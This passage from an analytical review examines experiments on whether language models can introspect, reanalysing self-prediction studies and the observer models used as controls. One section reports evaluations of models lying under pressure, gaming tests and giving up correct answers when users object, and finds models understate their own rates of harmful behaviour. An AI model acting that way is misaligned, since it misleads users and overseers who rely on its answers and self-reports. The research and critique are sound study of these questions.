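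Binder and colleagues asked about a property of the model's answer, such as its second character, because asking what the answer would be is too easy to get right. When asked "What would you say if I asked you for the next country?", a model can ignore the first half of the sentence and name a country. It would be right nearly every time without treating the question as one about itself. To give the second character, it has to settle on an answer and then work out something about it.

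Some of their questions don't fully close this loophole. They also asked for the first word of the response, which in the animal lists is usually the whole response. A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the LessWrong post presenting the research, suspected that the training had mostly taught the models to ignore the hypothetical wording. Someone replied that even this strategy could be called introspective, since people also learn about their values by imagining themselves in a situation and noticing what they would do. An observer that ignored the wording would give its own answer rather than the subject's, so the strategy would still produce a self-advantage. The advantage also held for most of the properties, including some that a model can't report just by starting to answer the original prompt.

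The models had to respond without first writing out any reasoning. Otherwise the subject could have written "Togo" and read off the second letter, which Binder and colleagues thought would make the task too easy to be informative. They suspect that the subject does something similar internally, by self-simulation.

They calculated the baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer, separately for each subject, dataset and property, because it varies widely. If 30% of the animals a model names have "a" as their second letter, always answering "a" gets 30% of those questions right, while always giving the most common answer to a yes-or-no question gets at least half right. A single baseline would make the models look skilled on the yes-or-no questions and unskilled on the rest.

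### What training alone achieves

Finetuning made all three models in this comparison much better at predicting their own behavior on the test datasets. GPT-4o went from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5 from 16.3% to 37.3%.

Some of this improvement came from learning to answer the questions. Before the finetuning, the models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, for instance by replying that a language model can't predict what it would have said. Binder and colleagues counted these refusals as wrong answers. A model that answers half of the questions and scores 26% overall is right on about 52% of those it answers. The questions it answers may be the easier ones, but the low scores before training are still poor evidence that the models had no self-knowledge.

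Training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy about itself by 21 percentage points, but it beat its observers by only 0.8 points, or one question in 125. From examples of its behaviour, another model could learn almost everything GPT-3.5 had learned about itself. Without the observers, the 21 points would have looked like a large gain in self-knowledge. The 0.8-point difference was statistically significant (p = .002), which means only that the test had enough questions to detect a very small difference.

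The overall accuracies also average over questions of very different difficulty. After training, the two strongest subjects scored as follows on some of the properties:

| Property of the subject's own answer | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is among certain options | 92.3% | 89.3% |
| Whether it takes a described ethical stance | 86.8% | 72.7% |
| Whether it starts with a vowel | 74.4% | 64.0% |
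| First word | 63.2% | 67.3% |
| Whether it is an even number | 60.7% | 63.2% |
| Second character | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Third word | 8.8% | 6.2% |

A score of 49.8% on the second character is more impressive than 60.7% on even numbers, where random guessing would get about 50%. The average near 49% combines scores that differ between kinds of question. It would rise or fall if the experimenters had asked more questions of one kind, so averages from studies that use different questions can't be compared directly.

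### Both models as subject and observer

The main comparison used each model in both roles. All the figures are accuracies on the test datasets.

| | Predicting Llama | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, after training | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o, after training | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama's self-advantage is 48.5 − 31.8 = 16.7 points, and GPT-4o's is 49.4 − 36.6 = 12.8 points. Neither number shows much on its own. Llama might have beaten GPT-4o at predicting Llama's answers because it is better at this sort of question, whichever model the question is about. Comparing Llama's predictions of itself with its predictions of GPT-4o would also be inconclusive, because GPT-4o's answers might be harder to predict.

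The four numbers together can remove both problems, if skill and difficulty add up:

accuracy = the predictor's skill + how predictable the target is + a bonus for predicting oneself

When Llama and GPT-4o both predict Llama, the target is the same, so its predictability cancels. What remains is the difference in skill and the bonus:

16.7 = (Llama's skill − GPT-4o's skill) + bonus

When both predict GPT-4o, the difference in skill has the opposite sign:

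12.8 = (GPT-4o's skill − Llama's skill) + bonus

Adding the two equations removes skill as well, and leaves twice the bonus:

bonus = ½ × (16.7 + 12.8) = 14.75 points

The same equations put Llama about 2 points ahead of GPT-4o in general skill at these predictions, although GPT-4o was the more capable model on most tests. The experimenters finetuned the two models through different companies' services, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method, so "skill" here includes how well the finetuning worked.

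The calculation assumes that the effects add. If, for some technical reason, GPT-4o's finetuning helped it more with its own answers than with Llama's, the extra help would count towards the bonus. All four accuracies lie between 30% and 50%, so none is near a ceiling that would shrink the differences.

The calculation also doesn't remove the effect of similarity. Every model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so anything that makes similar models easier to predict will look the same as an advantage in predicting oneself. Llama may learn its own answers more easily because the same training shaped both those answers and the way it learns from examples. An almost identical model, trained by Meta on nearly the same text, might predict Llama just as well. In the human studies, an observer who shares the subject's tastes can do well by answering for himself, and the experimenter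 can look for such observers. Binder and colleagues had no observer that was nearly identical to the subject. The closest was GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which scored 34.9% when predicting GPT-4, while GPT-4 scored 48.6% on itself, a gap of 13.7 points. Coming from the same company evidently wasn't enough to close the gap, but the two models may still differ a great deal. Later researchers have used stronger observers.

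The size of the advantage also depends on the experimenters' choice of models that behaved differently from each other and prompts that brought out the differences. This choice was sensible because two models that always gave the same answers could predict each other perfectly, and the test could not reveal any advantage. But the 14.75-point figure therefore comes from material chosen to reveal an advantage. On everyday prompts, where models agree more often, an observer could score well by giving its own answer, and the advantage would probably be smaller.

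### An earlier test with more similar models

Two years earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had crossed two models in the same way in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained each model to estimate the probability that it would answer a trivia question correctly. For the ground truth, they sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and calculated the fraction that were right. They added a small component that turned the model's internal activations at the end of a question into a probability, and finetuned the whole model to make that probability match the fraction.

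The estimates were good, but they might have reflected only how hard each question was for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same design and size but different training text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection, and Model B on one pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The two models mostly got the same questions right and wrong, so the informative questions were those that only one of them got right. A's average estimate of its own chance of being right was 46.3% on the 650 questions that only A got right and 40.8% on the 826 that only B got right. B's average estimate for itself was 40.9% on A's questions and 47.7% on its own.

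Each model gave higher probabilities to the set of questions it could answer. If both had been measuring general difficulty, they would have given higher probabilities to the same set. But the differences were only 5.5 and 6.8 points. Each model had also trained on its own successes and failures, so it might have learned which topics it was good at.

To deal with this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they finetuned both A and B on A's results, and separately finetuned both on B's. They scored each version by how often it ranked a question the target model could answer above one it couldn't. Random guessing would score 50%.

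| | Predicting what A knows | Predicting what B knows |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 86.33% | 84.60% |
| Starting from B | 86.31% | 87.17% |

B predicted itself better than A did, by 2.57 points, but A had almost no advantage over B at predicting A. Kadavath and colleagues called the results mixed but encouraging. The calculation above makes them look less mixed:

½ × (0.02 + 2.57) ≈ 1.3 points

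The equations also put B about 1.3 points ahead of A in general skill. If that is right, both models had the same small self-advantage. B's greater skill cancelled A's self-advantage when the models predicted A, and added to B's own when they predicted B. But four single scores can't show whether such small differences would recur if the researchers repeated the training.

The advantage is far smaller than the 14.75 points between Llama and GPT-4o. The two studies used different scales and questions, which may explain part of the difference. An observer can also judge how well known the answer to a trivia question is, which largely determines whether a model knows it, just as other people's results predicted what Nelson and colleagues' students would recognise. But A and B were much more alike than Llama and GPT-4o, since they had the same design and were both trained on the high-quality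 text. If part of the advantage in the later study came from similarity, models this alike should show a smaller gap.

### Attempts to explain the advantage away

Binder and colleagues tested several other explanations, including that the observer needed more examples. They trained GPT-4o on increasing numbers of Llama's answers. Its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 answers, well below the 48.5% Llama achieved when predicting itself. So more examples of the same kind wouldn't have closed the gap, although different information about Llama might have.

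The 35.2% is also higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison. If the higher figure is the fairer measure of what GPT-4o can learn about Llama, Llama's self-advantage falls from 16.7 to 13.3 points, and the combined estimate falls from 14.75 to about 13. The conclusion still holds, but the combined estimate is not precise to two decimal places.

The wording might also have confused the observer, since the questions referred to another model's response as "your" response. The experimenters replaced "you" with "another model" in the questions that GPT-4o received about GPT-4. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%.

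A third possibility was that the subject already knew facts about itself before the experiment, perhaps from its original training. Binder and colleagues replied that the models had predicted themselves badly before finetuning, when only GPT-4o beat the baseline, and only slightly. The refusals weaken this reply. A better check was whether each model's predictions about itself before finetuning fitted its own behaviour better than the other models' behaviour. Refusals lower both scores, so they can't create a difference between them. The predictions of GPT-4o and Llama fitted their own behaviour better, but those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did not. The two models with the clearest self-advantage after finetuning therefore seem to have had some of it beforehand. This doesn't show where the advantage came from, but specific memories are an unlikely source, because a model's training text is very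 unlikely to have included what that model would say after "sheep, lion, cow".

The experimenters also considered whether finetuning had made the subjects' behaviour simpler and therefore easier to predict. They selected prompts so that the answers were about as varied after training as before, and the advantage remained.

### Predicting how often, as well as what

Suppose that, at a temperature above 0, a model responds to a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character of its response is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. If its predictions are well calibrated, it will also predict "a" about 70% of the time when asked repeatedly.

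Binder and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 1,000 prompts at a temperature of 1 and compared the frequencies with those of the predictions. For the second character of Llama's responses to the animal lists, the average error was 23.0 before any training. It fell to 8.7 after self-training but was still 21.3 for the cross-trained observer.

This is harder for an observer to match than the ordinary score, because the examples contained only the subject's most likely answer to each prompt and didn't show whether the model would have given it 51% or 99% of the time. The observer could have learned which letters were common across many prompts, but not how close the decision was on any one of them. Self-trained models were also well calibrated on their second and third most likely answers, although the training examples contained nothing about those. GPT-4o showed similar improvements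 on various properties, but Llama's improvements were smaller on properties other than the second character.

### Predicting a changed self

If a self-trained model has only memorised how it behaves, its predictions should become outdated when its behaviour changes. The experimenters tested this by finetuning the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, none of which asked for a prediction. They then asked the altered model about its behaviour on new prompts where that behaviour had changed.

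| Property | Matches its new behaviour | Matches its old behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 43.6% | 22.5% |
| Second character | 33.8% | 23.7% |
| Third character | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| Ethical stance | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| Among certain options | 66.4% | 33.6% |
| Average | 35.4% | 21.7% |

The altered model's predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour on every property. The rows with the largest differences are a little misleading, though. The two percentages add up to 100 for both ethical stance and the options, because these are yes-or-no questions and the right answer had switched on the selected prompts, so every prediction had to match either the new behaviour or the old. It is more useful to compare the 76.0% with the 50% expected from random guessing.

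The overall figure of 35.4% is also well below GPT-4o's 49.4% before the change. The two sets of prompts differ, which may explain part of the drop, but the predictions don't seem to have fully adjusted to the change. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

This experiment had no observer. A second model could have learned the subject's old behaviour, seen the same 1,000 answers from Claude, and predicted how the subject would change. Binder and colleagues thought another model was unlikely to generalise from those answers in the same way, and called the result indirect evidence. The result counts against a fixed self-description, as does the finding by Carlson and colleagues that people's reports follow a shift in their preferences, but neither measures a self-advantage.

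### Where self-prediction failed

The models were less accurate at predicting properties of later parts of their responses. GPT-4o correctly predicted the first character of its answer 58.4% of the time, the second 49.3% and the third 38.7%. Its accuracy fell faster for whole words, from 61.6% for the first to 15.1% for the second and 8.6% for the third. Since a model writes each word based on the ones before it, predicting the third word means working out the first two without writing them down.

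Most models couldn't beat the baseline on properties of long responses, such as the number of words, the name of a story's main character, or whether a film review would be positive. Most also couldn't predict whether they would be swayed if a user responded to an answer with "Are you sure?", which users would want a model to be able to predict. They did no better at predicting whether their answer to a question would be correct, even though Kadavath and colleagues had trained their models to do this. The difference may be due to the method, because Kadavath and colleagues trained specifically for that estimate and read it from an added component rather than from the model's words.

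Binder and colleagues tried these harder properties in earlier experiments but left them out of the main evaluation, reasoning that if no model can predict a property, there is no advantage to look for. This is a reasonable way to test whether a self-advantage exists at all. But the averages of 48.5% and 49.4% therefore cover only properties that the experimenters already expected models to be able to predict, so they don't show how common such self-knowledge is.

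Self-training also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. The experimenters tested their trained models on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures what models know about themselves and their circumstances. They also used tasks from OpenAI's collection of evaluations, including one in which copies of a model have to coordinate without communicating. The models improved on a task that closely resembled their training, but not consistently on the others. A model that could consult its own states in a general way should have become better at guessing what its copy would choose. These models seem to have learned something narrower, a way of answering brief questions about brief responses.

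These failures are weak evidence about current systems. The harder properties required working through several steps without writing them down, which the models of 2024 did poorly. Anyone who runs the test on a newer model should include the harder properties again, since the old limits may no longer hold.

### The definition and the experiment

Binder and colleagues say that a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given all of the first model's training data and asked the same question, doesn't. This criterion resembles Nisbett and Wilson's and rules out similar cases. A model that correctly identifies the second digit of 9 × 4 isn't introspecting, since many models would give the same answer. A model that names the company that made it isn't introspecting either, since its training data or instructions probably contained the name.

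The observers in the experiment had much less information than the definition allows. They were given about 30,000 examples of the subject's behaviour and none of the text it was originally trained on. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that the examples are roughly as useful for this purpose as the missing information.

The assumption is plausible in one way, because examples of the subject's behaviour are more relevant than an enormous mass of text, which an observer could probably do little with. But the text might contain information that the examples leave out. Suppose Llama tends to say "goat" after "sheep, lion, cow" because it was trained on many farm stories. An observer trained on how Llama continues lists of countries and colours won't learn about the farm stories, while one trained on the same text as Llama might. Llama would then beat the observer in the experiment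 but only tie with the observer described in the definition. The self-advantage also appeared on new prompts from the datasets used in training, where the observer had been trained on Llama's continuations of many similar lists, so unfamiliar kinds of prompt can't be the whole explanation.

The definition also requires the observer to be stronger than the subject, which is true only when GPT-4o predicts Llama. That half of the experiment therefore fits the definition better, although reversing the roles is useful for cancelling out differences in skill.

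Even if the experiment matched the definition perfectly, some doubt would remain, because one observer's failure to work something out from the data doesn't prove that nobody could. The published paper notes this in a footnote. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* cites the definition when it warns against reading too much into a result that satisfies a measurable stand-in for introspection, since the behaviour may come from processes quite unlike those in human minds. The results support the more modest claim that, after finetuning, some 2024 models predicted simple properties of their own short answers more accurately than other models trained on the same number of examples of those answers.

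## Stronger observers for language models

A woman may predict her own choice of film more accurately than a stranger can, but a twin sister with the same tastes might do just as well by naming the one she would pick herself.

Llama's advantage over GPT-4o could have a similar cause, because GPT-4o had to learn another company's model from examples, while Llama could draw on tendencies it already had. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that two models may predict each other badly only because they were trained on different text or learn differently from examples. Finetuning the outside model narrows this gap but does not close it.

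Researchers have since used observers that are harder to beat. Some resemble the subject, some read the text it has just written, and some are simple classifiers given only its prompt.

### Models that resemble the subject

Linguists often ask people whether a sentence sounds right, and treat the answers as evidence of the rules those people know. Some linguists now ask language models the same questions. They can also look at the probability a model gives each sentence, which Song and colleagues used as the ground truth.

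They took pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, so that only one of the two is grammatical. For each pair, they calculated the model's direct preference:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model questions such as which of two sentences was better English, to be answered "1" or "2", and measured how much more probable one answer was than the other. They asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, so a habit of answering "1" would cancel out. If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its reported preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than they follow another model's.

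The researchers compared 21 open models from four families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without finetuning them. They used the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since pairs that every model gets right can't reveal a self-advantage.

They measured similarity in two ways. The first was a ranking based on how the models were made, which puts the model itself first, then a copy trained from a different random starting point, then a version that differs only in whether it has had extra training to follow instructions, then others in its family, and finally unrelated models. The second was the correlation between two models' direct preferences, which requires no knowledge of where the models came from.

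All the models judged grammar better than chance, so they evidently understood the questions. But their reported preferences never correlated more than .25 with the preferences measured directly from any model's probabilities, including their own. Similar models matched each other's reports somewhat better than dissimilar ones did. A model's own probabilities matched its reports significantly better than those of unrelated models did, but only by .03, and they had no significant advantage over those of more closely related models. When the researchers held the measured similarity constant, unrelated models and members of the same family matched the reports about .05 better than the subject did.

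The researchers repeated the experiment with a simpler task, choosing which of two words better continues a text. They used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two have no right answer that could lead every model to the same choice. Again, being the same model gave no advantage beyond that of being similar.

A model that reads its own probabilities might still show no advantage beyond what similarity predicts, so the missing effect is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the subject's answers are a noisy reading of its probabilities and correlate .20 with them, and the noise is unrelated to either model's probabilities. If another model's probabilities correlate .90 with the subject's, the subject's answers should correlate about .20 × .90 = .18 with that model's probabilities. If the similarity between the two models'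 probabilities is only .50, the figure is .10. The expected correlation rises in a straight line with similarity and reaches .20 at a similarity of 1, which is the subject's own result. The subject would therefore have no additional advantage.

Under this account, though, the correlation should fall towards zero as similarity does, and it fell too slowly. The less similar models did better than the line predicts, which suggests that the subjects' answers drew on knowledge of English that the models share.

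The questions were also about English, not about the model itself. A speaker can know that a sentence full of rare words is grammatical and still be very unlikely to say it. For models with at least 70 billion weights, direct answers about grammar were more accurate than judgments based on the models' probabilities, so the answers may have come from a better source. The result gives linguists good reason not to treat a model's answers as a measure of its probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model could report those probabilities if asked.

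### Other models' behaviour as the observer

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models directly about their own conduct, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and gaming a test. In one, a model answers questions on many academic subjects, and a user objects to its correct answers. The model predicts how often it abandons a correct answer in each subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A high score means that the model can largely predict in which subjects it gives in more often, even if the rates it predicts are wrong.

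The researchers tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They varied what the predictor knew and whom the question was about. The correlations below are with the subject's own behaviour, averaged over models and evaluations.

| Prediction | Information | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
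| The subject about itself | Description of the situation | .04 |
| The subject about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | .16 |
| The subject about itself | Its own results in other situations | .19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the subject | The subject's results in other situations | .28 |
| The subject about itself | The exact test questions | .24 |
| The subject about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | .28 |
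| Average of other models' predictions about themselves | The exact test questions | .35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | Their results on the same test | .53 |

Seeing the test questions improved the subjects' predictions, but asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking about the subject. The difference between .24 and .28 could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4's lead over subjects who had the same records is less likely to be due to chance, with a 95% interval of .02 to .19. So the subjects made no better use of their own histories than an outsider did.

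The .35 correlation is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because it comes from averaging several models' predictions, which removes some of their random errors. One model's predictions about itself correlated .25 on average with another model's behaviour. If about ten such sets of predictions correlate .45 with each other, averaging them would be enough to raise .25 to .35. It is fairer to compare single models, where a model's predictions correlated .27 with its own behaviour and .25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of .02.

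The average of other models' behaviour was the best predictor. Similarly, in the study by Nelson and colleagues, other people's results predicted a student's results better than the student's own feelings of knowing did.

Blandfort and Pawar use this average mainly to estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular. If it correlates r with the subject's behaviour, and measurement error limits even a perfect predictor to a correlation of c, then

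share specific to the subject = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

With r at .60 and c at .90, the share is about 56%. It was about 4% for a test of which academic fields the models find hard, because they mostly find the same ones hard. A tie there means little, since knowing what is hard for models in general is enough to predict nearly everything the test measures. The share reached about 97% on tests in which models carry out long tasks with software tools. A tie is more informative there, but the subjects saw only how each task began, so they may have failed because long tasks are hard to forecast.

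Once the researchers had allowed for other models' behaviour, the subjects' predictions from the exact questions still correlated .12 with their own behaviour (interval .05 to .20), explaining about 1.4% of the remaining variation. This correlation may reflect a little self-knowledge, or the subjects may have noticed things about the questions that the other models' average behaviour doesn't reflect.

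Asking models about themselves did have one clear effect, a bias in their own favor. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rates 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the questions. Dunning's students showed a similar bias, but the models had almost none of the extra discrimination that Epley and Dunning attributed to people.

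The frontier models' self-reports did no better than the smaller models', although the interval on the difference, −.12 to .17, does not rule out a real improvement. Finetuning four models on their own records taught them to predict the behaviour in those records, but it also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before finetuning. Their predictions of other kinds of behaviour did not improve.

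These results are compatible with the advantage that Binder and colleagues found on short answers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model works out a property of a single answer while producing it, so finetuning can teach the model to report that property. A rate across hundreds of situations doesn't appear in any one computation, so the model may have nothing to read it from. Consistent with this, Binder and colleagues' models had no self-advantage when predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway them, a task similar to the test with the objecting user.

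### Observers that read the subject's text

A model that has just written something has evidence about itself that a model trained on its past answers lacks. Comșa and Shanahan used such evidence in their temperature example. When they asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one. They had more success when they asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high".

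Comșa and Shanahan offered these as illustrations of a concept and did not measure accuracy. They also pointed out that any model could take over another model's conversation and carry on as if it had written the earlier part. This suggests that the right observer is a second model that reads the same text. If it answers as accurately as the model that wrote the text, the first model's answer needn't depend on anything private.

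Song and colleagues ran this comparison in their separate paper on temperature, and writers and observers both scored at chance. The sentences were about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Three of the four models answered "high" more often for the fictional animals, as expected if they based their answers on how odd the sentence was.

In a further condition, the model that wrote the sentence read it in a new session, as if someone else had written it. A model might judge its own sentence better because it knows how it usually writes, which would help in both sessions, or because it kept some trace of producing the sentence, which would help only in the original session. Neither advantage appeared.

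However, the comparison was slightly unfair to the writers. The observers gave their judgments at a temperature of 0, while each writer gave its judgment at the temperature it was trying to guess, which could be as high as 2. At high temperatures, random sampling would sometimes make a writer give the answer it had assigned a lower probability. Resetting the temperature to 0 after the writer finishes its sentence would remove this handicap. Longer samples of text would also help, since they should give observers enough evidence to beat chance, which would make a tie between writers and observers more informative.

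Comșa and Shanahan count a model's judgment based on its own text as introspection, but Song and colleagues reject this because a third party could make the same judgment without more computation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey also excludes any report that someone could infer from the model's earlier outputs. Giving an observer the same text is a practical way to apply his rule, because it shows how much a reader can infer.

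### Classifiers that see only the prompt

An observer may be able to infer the answer from a model's prompt even when the model has written nothing. This matters most in experiments that take their ground truth from the model's activations, because only the model seems to have access to them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested two such experiments in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by training predictors on the input alone.

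In the first, Li Ji-An and colleagues had a Llama model read short descriptions of conduct, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They trained a classifier on the model's activations to separate the ethical cases from the unethical ones. They then gave each sentence one of two labels, depending on where its activations fell along the direction the classifier had found. In a new session, they showed the model some sentences with their labels and asked it to label others. It did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

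But a label that separates kind acts from cruel ones is easy to guess from the sentence. To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The classifier still found a direction in the activations, and each sentence still had a definite position along it, but that position no longer corresponded to anything ethical. The model's accuracy fell to nearly what it would get by always giving the most common label.

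Besides ethics labels, Ji-An and colleagues had used labels based on the model's activations. They found the directions along which the activations varied most and labelled each sentence by its position along one of them. To predict these labels from the input alone, Singh and colleagues averaged the model's word embeddings in each sentence and trained a simple classifier on the result. Word embeddings are the lists of numbers that stand for each word or fragment before the model processes it. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model.

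Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran the second experiment, which concerned conflicts between a model's knowledge and the claims in its prompt. For example, the prompt might state that the capital of France is Rome when the model would otherwise answer Paris. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted these strengths into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues' predictor received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the sentence that connected them.

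| Level to predict | Model | Model's accuracy | Predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the known answer | Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% |
| Strength of the prompt's answer | Llama 3 70B | 54% | 55% |
| Strength of the known answer | Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% |
| Strength of the prompt's answer | Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 50% |

A predictor that saw the names "Paris" and "Rome" instead did about as well. Singh and colleagues suspect it was using something simple, such as how common the names are, since facts about things that appear often in a model's training data tend to be harder to change.

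The comparison of the two accuracies isn't quite even, because the models had 30 examples in their prompt while the predictor could learn from up to 450. The main conclusion, that the information was available in the names, still holds. But the difference makes it harder to call the result a tie, since a model with some private information could still be less accurate than a predictor that learned from more examples.

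The input-only predictors show that a model could have succeeded in these tasks without consulting its activations, but they can't show whether it consulted them. Nisbett and Bellows's study left a similar question open when observers matched the subjects on the applicant's intelligence. An experimenter could partly answer it by combining the model's answers with the predictor's, as Vazire and Mehl did with students and their friends. If the combination is more accurate than the predictor alone, the model has used something the predictor missed.

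The shuffled labels come closer to testing for access, because a model can infer little about them from a sentence's meaning. But a model with some access to its activations might still fail the test because it can't work out an arbitrary rule about them from a few examples. Passing would meet only one of Singh and colleagues' two conditions for introspection, since they also require the model to represent its own states as such.

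### A score with a hidden rule

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations on request. They showed a model labelled sentences and told it to imitate one of the labels, and its activations moved in the right direction. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, point out that the model could do this by writing, or preparing to write, an obviously kind sentence, for example. Anyone who had read the labelled sentences would know what sort of sentence to write.

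Their own design tries to give an outside reader no useful evidence. It copies a neuroscience method in which a person watches a circle grow or shrink with some pattern in her brain activity and tries to enlarge the circle without knowing what the pattern is. At the start, the experimenters tell the model to maximise a score while answering only with one fixed sentence. The model repeats the sentence 50 times and receives a score from 0 to 100 after each repetition. A classifier calculates the score from the model's activations, for instance from how positive their sentiment appears, but the experimenters don't tell the model this. In some sessions positive activations raise the score, in others they lower it, and in others the score is random.

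Aoki and colleagues did not compare the models with an outside observer. They argued instead that nobody could tell from the conversation which feature earns the points. They also tested whether models can change their internal states, which is a different ability from reporting them.

Aoki and colleagues made 120 comparisons between sessions that rewarded opposite states, across four Llama and Qwen models, three datasets and five depths in each network. In 45 comparisons, the final activations or the model's own rating of the sentence differed significantly in the rewarded direction. All the effects were small, at less than half a standard deviation for the activations. The sentiment dataset accounted for 24 of the 45, and one model, Qwen3-8B, accounted for 19. The researchers conclude that the models did not show reliable control.

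The small effects may come from the model reading its scores rather than from control. A run of high scores resembles praise, and reading praise might make a model's activations more positive. If the classifier already rates a sentence as positive, rewarding positivity will produce high scores, which could make the activations still more positive without any effort by the model. This would fit with the effects appearing mostly in the sentiment data. The control with random scores doesn't rule this out, because those scores average 50 whatever the sentence. A better control would show the same model the scores from one of its earlier sessions, which don't depend on its current activations.

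### Observers without training

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) make the more positive claim that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour. In one of their four tasks, a model predicts a particular word of its reply to a question. In another, it reads its own reply and picks which of several similar questions produced it. The observers were other models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. On average, models predicted themselves better than the observers predicted them (p = .021).

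These observers are weaker than Binder and colleagues' because they were not finetuned on the subject's behaviour. An untrained model's best guess about another model may be whatever it would say itself. Naphade and colleagues chose tasks on which models gave different answers, so that no model could succeed by knowing the usual answer, but this also made guesses based on the observer's own answer fail. Their result is evidence that, even without training, a model's predictions fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. But they did not control for how similar the observers were to the subject, and a close relative of the subject might have predicted its behaviour as well as the subject did.

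It is also unclear how strong the observers were. The text describes their score as the average over all the other models, but the results caption describes it as the average over the best-scoring ones, which would be harder to beat.

Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, how likely it would be to choose each side of an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. These predictions were closer to its choices after reasoning than the answers it gave when asked to decide immediately. The researchers interpreted this as knowledge of its own later behaviour. But telling any model to imagine careful reasoning might make its answer more considered, and the comparison had no outside observer, such as another model given the same instruction and asked to predict GPT-5.2's choices.

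The table lists the observer in each study and the explanation for a correct self-report that the observer can help to rule out.

| Study | Observer | Explanation it helps to rule out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, on grammar and word choice | Other models, some nearly identical to the subject | The subject matches itself only because it resembles itself | No extra match with itself; all correlations low |
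| Blandfort and Pawar | Other models' predictions and behaviour; questions about AI agents in general | The subject knows how AI models usually behave | Self-advantage of .02 |
| Comșa and Shanahan | None | None | Some correct reports of temperature |
| Song and colleagues, on temperature | Models that read the same sentence | The subject infers its temperature from its text | Tie at chance |
| Singh and colleagues | Classifiers that see only word embeddings | The subject infers the label from the prompt | Classifiers matched or beat the models |
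| Aoki and colleagues | None; fixed text and a hidden scoring rule | The subject works out the target from the conversation | Small effects in 45 of 120 comparisons |
| Naphade and colleagues | Other models, not finetuned | Any model could guess the answer | Self-advantage (p = .021), with no control for similarity |

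## Testing models' explanations of their own decisions

Most of the tests on language models so far have asked what a model would do. Nisbett and Wilson asked people why they had responded as they did. Such explanations are harder to check because someone has to vary the supposed cause. That is easier with a model than with a person, because an experimenter can show the model a job applicant's file with the spilled coffee and then, in a new session, the same file without it.

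### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini how heavily they weighed each attribute of the options they chose between, much as Morris, Carlson and colleagues had asked people about homes and films. They adapted a method from Betley and colleagues, who had finetuned models to be risk-seeking or risk-averse and found that the models could report the tendency. Plunkett's team invented 100 characters, most with familiar names, and assigned each a single kind of decision. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. They then finetuned both models on 50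 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The training examples included the characters' choices but not their weights.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights behind those choices. The estimates correlated .84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate sessions, the researchers asked each model to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without stating the choice. They also asked the original models, before finetuning, the same question. They then trained the finetuned models to report accurately by showing them the intended weights for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half.

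| Whose reports | Correlation with finetuned GPT-4o's weights | Correlation with finetuned GPT-4o-mini's weights |
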